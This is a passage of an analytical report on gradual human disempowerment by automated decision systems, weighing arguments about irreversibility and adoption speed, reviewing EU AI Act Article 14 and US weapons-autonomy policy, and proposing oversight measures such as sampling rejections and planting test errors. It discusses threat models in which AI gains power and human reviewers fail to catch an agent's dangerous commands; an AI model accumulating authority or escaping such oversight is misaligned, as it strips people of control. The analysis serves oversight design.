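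A more interesting reply is that the argument doesn't need this premise. One of the paper's authors told Davidson that people might "knowingly and deliberately" build AI that seeks power and hand power to it. A leader might agree to let the AI do as it pleases after a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then. Once some leaders take that deal, others have to take it too or lose their position before the hundred years begin. The lender that drops its two-day check because a rival answers in ten minutes faces a mild version of this pressure, and would face it even if its board had discussed the change for a week.

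Showing that a delegation was open, as in the case of Lavender, is therefore not very reassuring, because competition as well as inattention can lead people to give up too much authority.

Even a careful review might not settle whether humans are losing control. Christiano expects educated people to disagree sincerely about whether things are going well, because many of them really will be getting richer and the harms will look like familiar ones, such as corporate lobbying.

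### Whether people can take authority back

Courts, markets and elections exist partly to correct mistakes, and they have corrected some of these. A class action and federal penalties pushed Colorado to fix its rules, and a Chinese lender brought back loan officers when it lost business. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out such corrections. He writes that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes problems worse but none that slows them down, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through.

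Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI might provoke strikes, bans or worse long before anyone has lost much control, even if the fear were exaggerated. Davidson makes the milder argument that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, perhaps with help from AI, so he would leave most of the work until the problem appears.

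Correcting an error doesn't by itself restore human authority over the decision. After the lawsuit, Colorado had better rules in the same software. The European court's ruling on credit scores gives applicants more protection and a better explanation, but it doesn't bring back human underwriters. Courts, markets and elections also each miss some problems. Courts depend on people who know they have been wronged, and most rejected job applicants don't know. Companies lose business over problems that customers notice, and customers who want a loan in ten minutes don't miss a check they never saw. Voters can replace a minister, but the new minister inherits the same software and the same reduced staff.

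A slow shift to automation gives people more time to object, but it also allows more time for the last employees who could do the work without software to leave. If a fifth of an office's employees leave each year, only about 11% of those who once decided cases without software will still be there after ten years. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, which describes a chain in which people delegate to AI because they themselves are inefficient, lose their abilities as a result and find it ever harder to resist. The claim that they lose their abilities is shaky, because there is little direct evidence that professionals lose skills by working with AI.

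Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble for a different reason. When people use one system to correct another, they come to depend more heavily on the first. If most people lose their wages to AI, for example, governments can tax the companies that profit and pay everyone an income. That might work well, but people would then rely on the state for nearly everything. In the discussion with Davidson, a reply on Kulveit's behalf compared a worker who loses her savings but can earn more with a pensioner who loses his pension and may starve.

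Jedlička is right that anyone who predicts permanent loss has to explain why opposition would fail. The cases show that reversal can be expensive, but they include no example of people who tried hard to take authority back and permanently failed.

### Slow adoption and fast adoption

How much time people have depends on how quickly organisations adopt the technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for expecting slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In presenting the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society. Each stage has its own speed limits, including laws and habits, so he expects AI to transform society over decades. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect control to stay mainly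 with people and organisations, and a growing part of most jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean harmless. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they don't want to trivialise the work of adapting to AI, and that the resilience they recommend against catastrophes also matters for diffuse risks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well explain its readership, but it isn't a reason to think it is wrong.

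Events in 2026 are a better test, and they make "decades" look far too slow for pipelines where one company owns every stage and can change how millions of decisions are made by changing a setting. Credit scores took about eight years, from 1995 to 2003, to reach virtually all the mortgages in Standard & Poor's data. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would introduce its new moderation systems over the next few years, and by June language models had reportedly replaced half of its human review requests. Anthropic's automatic approval of commands went from an option to the default in five months.

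Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a few digital companies don't represent the whole economy. Kentucky law gave judges a risk score, but they mostly went back to their old habits. Hospitals and courts have to deal with unions, insurers, statutes and old computers, which will slow adoption there for years.

But laws and habits also slow down protection. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and as of December 2026 no court has decided whether its software discriminates. If companies adopt tools in months while rules take years, there is a long period in which nobody has settled who is responsible for what, which strongly favors authority drift.

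The prediction that people's jobs will increasingly consist of controlling AI is probably correct about what they will be paid to do, but they may not have any actual control. The testers who were nominally controlling a coding agent refused only 13.6% of its dangerous commands.

### Whether people would lose the ability to steer

It isn't obvious that ordinary people steer society now. Few citizens have any noticeable effect on interest rates or wars, and big companies ignored their customers long before they used chatbots. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues overstate how well institutions serve people today. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in a footnote to the paper, that they only want to show that AI threatens whatever alignment exists.

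The objection is also a reason for concern. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less to lose but weaker means of defending it. People can have influence as a group that none of them has alone. Ten thousand striking train drivers can bring down a government, even though one striking driver changes nothing, but they would lose this influence if the trains no longer needed drivers.

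Davidson's main objection is economic. People who no longer earn wages will still own shares, houses and companies. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income will go to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. Humans would then have most of the money, so they would decide what AI produces, including books, films and political arguments. He accepts that this would concentrate wealth among the few who own a lot of capital, but that is different from everyone losing control.

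Kulveit thinks this argument relies too much on money, because property is only as secure as the state that protects it, and culture affects what people want to buy. He mentions anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have almost no money but influence right-wing debate in the United States, including what some of the richest Americans think. Davidson answers that humans would still own the AI systems that produce culture. That is true, but owners who profit from attention may care little about how their systems affect everyone else's opinions.

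The two sides also disagree about how the economy, culture and politics affect one another. The paper's main point is that losses in each reinforce losses in the others, and its authors objected that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation. Davidson asked why the three wouldn't reinforce one another in the good direction, given that they start out good. This may be the most important question in the exchange, and an example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right.

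Suppose competition reduces people's economic influence by 4 points a year, and voters with full political influence can win back 6 points a year, or proportionally less if they have less influence. If their political influence falls below two-thirds of its full level, they can't win back all 4 points, so their economic influence declines. If this also reduces their political influence, the decline speeds up. Davidson describes a society above this threshold, and Kulveit and colleagues describe one below it. Nobody has measured where the threshold is, or whether real societies have one.

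Militaries have the strongest reason not to slow automation. Christiano expects that states that do so will quickly fall behind, economically and militarily. The obvious answer is an agreement that binds both sides, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) includes gradual disempowerment among the dangers such agreements should address.

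They also explain why an agreement to keep people in control of weapons would be difficult. Nuclear treaties worked partly because inspectors could take physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for instance, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. No instrument can verify human control of AI in this way. Two countries could promise that an officer will study every target for ten minutes, but neither could check that the other's officers weren't simply approving targets without studying them. Private companies also lead the development of AI, and the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Both countries might want people to keep control of their weapons and still fail to achieve this, because each suspects the other of cheating.

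### Whether it matters if the machines decide well

Many of the automated decisions described so far were better than the human ones they replaced. An algorithm made more profitable car loans than underwriters did, and nine judges in ten did worse than the bail algorithm when they overrode it. Davidson concludes more generally that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

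Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit (2025) about the paper, asks whether a gradual, peaceful loss of human power would be bad from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost much of its influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people today regret it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks but they may live better than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need to live. The aristocrats' loss was relative. Commoners wrote laws to protect themselves, and those laws also protected aristocrats, who had bodies, families and property too. It isn't clear that institutions run by AI would protect people as a side effect of protecting anything else.

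The evidence that software decides well also comes from tasks with a measurable goal, which is where Christiano would expect software to succeed. Researchers can show that an algorithm beats a loan officer because they can count who repaid, but they can't measure in the same way whether a welfare policy is fair. The successes therefore provide little evidence about how software would do on the tasks he was worried about.

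The premise allows that the systems may reliably serve people, so a good record isn't an objection to it. How reliable they would have to be depends on whether people could still intervene. Suppose the systems start out serving people well, with a 1% chance each year of a serious failure. If nobody can correct a failure, the chance of a lasting one within a century is 63%. If people can catch and reverse nine failures in ten, that chance drops to about 10%. Human control is therefore worth keeping even if people usually make worse decisions than AI, as long as they would notice a disaster and could act on it.

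Danaher would add that there is a problem even if no failure ever occurs. A woman who loses her housing support under a rule that no one can explain has grounds to complain, even if the rule is a good one. Experiments on override rates can't settle how much her complaint should count against better outcomes for other families, because that is a question about values.

### How far the cases take the argument

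The cases provide good evidence that the people who used to decide lost authority, and fairly good evidence that there was no overall review, at least in credit and probably in hiring. They provide little evidence of irreversibility. The remaining two premises rest on extrapolation. In all of these cases, the economy still needed workers, the state still needed taxpayers and the army still needed soldiers, so the cases cannot show how institutions would act without those needs.

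The cases also don't support the three outcomes equally. The evidence for worse decisions is mixed, since software made some decisions worse and others better. Concentrated power has the most support, since vendors, executives and commanders repeatedly gained influence that clerks, moderators and analysts lost. The argument that automation could leave no one in control is coherent, but there is no example of this happening.

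Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of that argument and found it "more convincing than I expected" but still unlikely. That seems about right if the claim is that everybody loses power. It is considerably more plausible that most people would lose power, and that wouldn't require the leaders at the top to misjudge their own interests.

The most useful new evidence would be a case where an organisation had the legal right, the money and a sincere wish to put people back in charge of its decisions, but still couldn't do it after several years. That would be the first real support for the premise that the loss of control is irreversible.

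## Rules and designs meant to keep human authority real

Keeping people in charge of a decision is easier than putting them back later, and policies usually try to do this by requiring a human reviewer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials are free to disagree with it, and seven add that human involvement must be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty systems easier to adopt.

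Reviewing software's output is hard because an agency usually buys software that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Wilson and colleagues cite a later review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly on decisions, and the pairs made gains where the AI was no better than the people. A pair that did worse than the software may still have done better than an unaided person, but the review suggests that reviewers add least where organisations most want to automate.

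Green also argues that requiring a human reviewer makes people less critical of the software. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't resolve the court's doubts about its accuracy.

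Suppose an agency would reject a program that is wrong in 10% of cases if no one reviewed its decisions, but buys it because it expects a reviewer to catch most of the errors. If the reviewer catches only one in five, 8% of decisions are still wrong.

### Blame without control

The reviewer may also take the blame for the failures of a system they had limited control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

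One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane manually. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The angle then became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

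Elish objects that responsibility stayed with the pilots while much of the control moved elsewhere. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and she doesn't claim that the pilots made no mistakes. The hiring manager whose signature goes on 595 rejection emails is in a similar position to the pilots.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public mostly blamed the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects operators to be blamed mainly after a sudden, well-publicised accident. A hiring filter that wrongly rejects a few people every day is unlikely to cause one, so probably nobody will take the blame for its errors.

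In a case Green describes, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system quickly blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Unlike the detective on the case, he and the vendors could have decided not to use it.

### What a required reviewer still adds

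A reviewer who catches few errors can still be useful. Her approvals are recorded with her name and the time, so a court or a journalist can later find out that she approved 300 denials in an hour. Her review also delays the decision, and someone may notice a mistake in the meantime. She can also refuse to approve a decision. If a housing office received an unlawful order, one clerk's refusal to carry it out might matter more than years of routine approvals.

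These benefits require that the record show how long she had the file open, that the decision not take effect before she acts, and that her employer be unable to punish her for refusing. She doesn't have to be better than the software at ordinary cases, so experiments on accuracy don't count against these benefits.

This is a good argument for keeping the reviewer, but it doesn't justify buying software that would be unacceptable without her. An agency can keep her and still evaluate the software on the assumption that she will catch nothing, until tests show otherwise. Green proposes much the same burden of proof, and he doesn't want agencies simply to remove human oversight.

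### How regulators define meaningful involvement

European data protection law restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve". To prevent this, a body representing the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office added that the rule still covers a decision that someone has merely "rubber-stamped".

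Green finds three requirements in this and similar guidance. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the system's output. He doubts that meeting them would improve decisions much. Most judges and social workers can already disagree, explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and people give extra weight to whatever factors an algorithm emphasises, often without noticing.

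The guidance also warns that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. This test would penalise the agreeing official at the hiring agency but pass an uninformed official who refused every tenth application at random.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications or assesses people's creditworthiness. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, at least two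 competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can waive this for police and border control.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | Article 14 applies from |
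|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change of design |

Under the exemption in the last row, a vendor that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without ever meeting Article 14. This gives the vendor a reason not to redesign it. But systems meant for public bodies must comply by August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

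Article 14 also sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. A recruiter with 1,000 applications and time to review 40 could have every power the article requires and never use them on the other 960. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much responsibility on providers, although bias also comes from the setting where people work. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop an employer from doubling the recruiter's workload. The paper adds that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. A recruiter could pass a quiz on automation bias and still approve everything.

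The July amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Weapons, and software that only recommends

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. In the United States, the main policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive's definitions depend mainly on what the human operator does in selecting and engaging targets.

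The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers missiles that pick their own targets but leaves out software like Maven. A program can propose 1,000 targets a day without counting as an autonomous weapon, as long as a person selects each one, even if that person has 43 seconds to do it.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat the software that connects detection to attack as a separate weapon system, which would partly close the gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July while the update was still pending, recommends only tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

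A Senate committee voted to put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee's draft would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. A law is harder to change than a directive, but "appropriate" could still be read to allow either ten minutes or ten seconds of review per target.

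The international commitments are vaguer still. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). This wording covers more than military decisions but commits neither country to a procedure. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes the understanding as applying to major strikes and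 notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

Bessent's version would have changed little in the cases known so far, even if both countries had kept to it. People were involved in the strike on the school in Minab, in the near-boarding of the Chinese ship and, by the officers' account, in every approval of a Lavender target.

### Eight practical measures

Organisations could adopt any of the following measures now, without waiting for better rules. Each protects different steps of a pipeline.

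| Measure | Steps it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rejected cases | Filtering and ranking | Staff time |
| Planting known errors | Recommendation and approval | Making realistic errors and removing them in time |
| Recording a human judgement first | Recommendation | Much of the time the software saves |
| Minimum review times and caseload limits | Approval | More staff or longer waits |
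| Deciding random cases without the system | Filtering, ranking and recommendation | Worse decisions in those cases, if the software is better |
| Publishing thresholds | Filtering and ranking | People can game them |
| An inventory with a named approver | All of them together | Senior managers' time |
| Expiry dates | All of them | Repeated reviews |

The evidence for these rules and designs is uneven. Experiments support having people record their own judgement before they see the system's output, but the case for most of the others rests on arithmetic and on what has gone wrong without them.

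### How many rejected cases to read

Suppose an employer wants to know whether its filter wrongly rejects as many as 2% of the people it removes. A recruiter draws rejected applications at random and reads them. If 2% are wrongful, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none of them is $0.98^n$. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the recruiter needs

$$1 - 0.98^n \ge 0.95, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3,$$

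or 149 applications. The number is practically the same whether the filter rejected 5,000 people or 5 million. At three minutes each, reading them takes about seven and a half hours. If the filter rejects 50,000 people a year, a 2% error rate means 1,000 wrongful rejections, so a day's reading seems cheap.

The sample can detect a problem but can't measure it precisely. If the recruiter finds three wrongful rejections among the 149, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 6%. Finding only one is weak evidence that the rate is as high as 2%, because even if the rate were 0.5%, the sample would contain at least one about half the time.

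The calculation also assumes that the recruiter recognises every good candidate. If she recognises only 70% of them, she needs 213 applications. An employer that wants the same assurance about applicants over 50 needs 149 from that group alone, because a filter can be accurate overall and still treat one group badly.

The same method works for cases that software ranked too low for anyone to reach, such as the warehouse applicant in 112th place. It requires a list of the people who were passed over, so an employer whose search doesn't produce one would first have to start keeping one.

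### Testing reviewers and giving them time

Planting errors in the work under review measures what reviewers catch, which approval rates can't do. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands, for example, it learned how little its testers were checking. Planting errors also gives reviewers more reason to look, because there is more to find.

The organisation has to remove planted test cases before they take effect. A lender can stop a fake loan before paying it out, but an air force should plant false targets only in exercises. Managers should be careful about punishing reviewers who miss planted cases, because reviewers who fear a test might start refusing anything unusual.

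Having people record their own judgement before they see the recommendation has more direct support. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision first. But the medical experts who estimated tumour cells also made their own estimates first, and they still accepted some wrong advice.

The time added by having reviewers judge a file before they see the software's recommendation is easy to limit. If judging a file from scratch takes 10 minutes and checking a recommendation takes 2, judging first adds 8 minutes to every case. Doing it in a random tenth of cases adds an average of only 0.8 minutes per case and still shows how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the recommendation.

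Some agencies require written reasons for overrides, which Green lists among the measures that need more testing. This requirement could make agreeing the easier option. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, approvals included, so that agreeing wouldn't save work.

Minimum review times are meant to prevent 20-second approvals, but a reviewer can leave a file open while she answers email. A caseload limit is probably better because it constrains the manager. If 10 clerks may each decide at most 30 cases a day and 400 cases arrive, the manager must hire more clerks, let 100 cases wait, or openly ask for permission to automate them. Without the limit, the clerks would spend less time on each case.

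The experiments on defaults and on tissue samples give only mixed evidence that more time helps.

### Deciding some cases without the software

An organisation can also set aside a random share of cases for people to decide without the software. This lets it compare their decisions with the software's and keeps staff in practice. If the software screens applicants, this means interviewing a few of those it rejected.

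Setting cases aside for people to decide leads to more mistakes if people are less accurate than the software. Suppose an office sets aside 200 of its 10,000 cases a year, and clerks get 15% of them wrong where the software would get 5% wrong. The office should expect about 20 extra mistakes a year. It could have the software check the clerks' decisions before they take effect and send any disagreement to a second clerk.

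The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends regular practice of this kind and compares it to pilots flying without the autopilot. It also recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override a system, because a reviewer's presence proves little. It argues that checking requires expertise, which people maintain by doing the work the software has taken over. That is plausible, and the two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. But the colonoscopy findings are mixed on whether professionals lose skill, so *The oversight paradox* goes too far in suggesting that in many cases overseers could no longer do the job alone.

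The stronger reason for having staff practise may be that it lets an organisation return to human decisions later. A lender whose officers decide 2% of loans unaided still has people who know how to assess a loan. The Chinese lender that wanted human judgement again had to hire people who could do this.

### Keeping track of the total

Publishing thresholds lets outsiders notice changes that a written policy doesn't reveal. If a platform had to announce that it had lowered its threshold for automatic removal from 95% to 90% confidence, users could ask about the 1,000 extra harmless posts it would remove each day in the earlier example. But scammers could also adjust their posts until they scored 89%. A platform could instead give the exact threshold to a regulator and publish only how many cases each step settles. These counts need common definitions, though, as the contradictory reports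 under the Digital Services Act show.

Publication doesn't control how people use a number, as the history of the 620 credit score shows.

An inventory of every automated step deals more directly with authority drift. It lists who approved each step, what the step settles and how many cases a person can still alter. A named manager then has to approve the total. In the housing office, the director would have had to sign a page stating that clerks could now alter only 7% of decisions. She might still have signed it and automated the office, but she would have delegated authority knowingly and openly.

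The approver must control both the software and the staffing. A junior compliance officer who signs the page but can't change anything is another moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures they had no power to prevent.

An expiry date ends permission for an automated step after, say, two years unless the approver renews it. This reverses the usual default, in which automation continues if nobody acts. The steps should all expire on the same day. If the prefilled forms come up for renewal in March and the staff cuts in October, each will again look harmless on its own.

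Renewal could easily become a formality as well. If no clerk still knows how to decide a case, the director has to renew regardless of what the review finds. An expiry date therefore gives the director a real choice only if the office has kept some people in practice at deciding cases.

### Overseeing the whole system

Several of these measures check the system's overall behaviour without requiring anyone to approve each case. Green thinks such "institutional oversight" should replace human review as the main safeguard for government algorithms. Under his proposal, an agency must explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and a public or democratically accountable body must approve the justification before the agency can use the algorithm.

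He would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, how far to rely on software depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests, software can do most of the work. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. They should also do so in mixed cases, unless trials show that the software improves their decisions. The agency would run those trials first with volunteers and then with the officials who will use the system, and would keep monitoring the system afterwards.

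Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. But none of the policies in Green's survey required an agency to test an algorithm together with people before adopting it.

Checking the whole system can reveal problems, such as the bias in the résumé-screening experiment, that no reviewer could see in a single file. It also puts responsibility on the people who chose the software and set the caseload.

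A council can approve a 200-page report without reading it, in which case the higher-level review is nominal too. A check can also go out of date. According to the Israeli officers, the army's sample of Lavender's names no longer represented the full list after officers lowered the threshold. An approval should therefore lapse whenever someone changes a threshold, a data source or the group of people the system covers.

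Good average results don't help someone whose case was decided wrongly. A woman who wrongly loses her housing support needs a person who can read her file and reverse the decision, so agencies would still need human appeals.

Agencies could make time for these checks by using reviewers' hours differently. Suppose a housing office has 1,000 hours of clerks' time a year for 10,000 cases. Spread evenly, that is six minutes per file, enough to click through a recommendation but hardly enough to question it. The office could instead spend 75 hours reading 149 refusals at half an hour each and 200 hours deciding 200 random cases without the software. The remaining 725 hours would cover 1,450 appeals and unusual cases at half an hour each. Clerks would see fewer than one file in five, but they would have enough time with each to change their minds.
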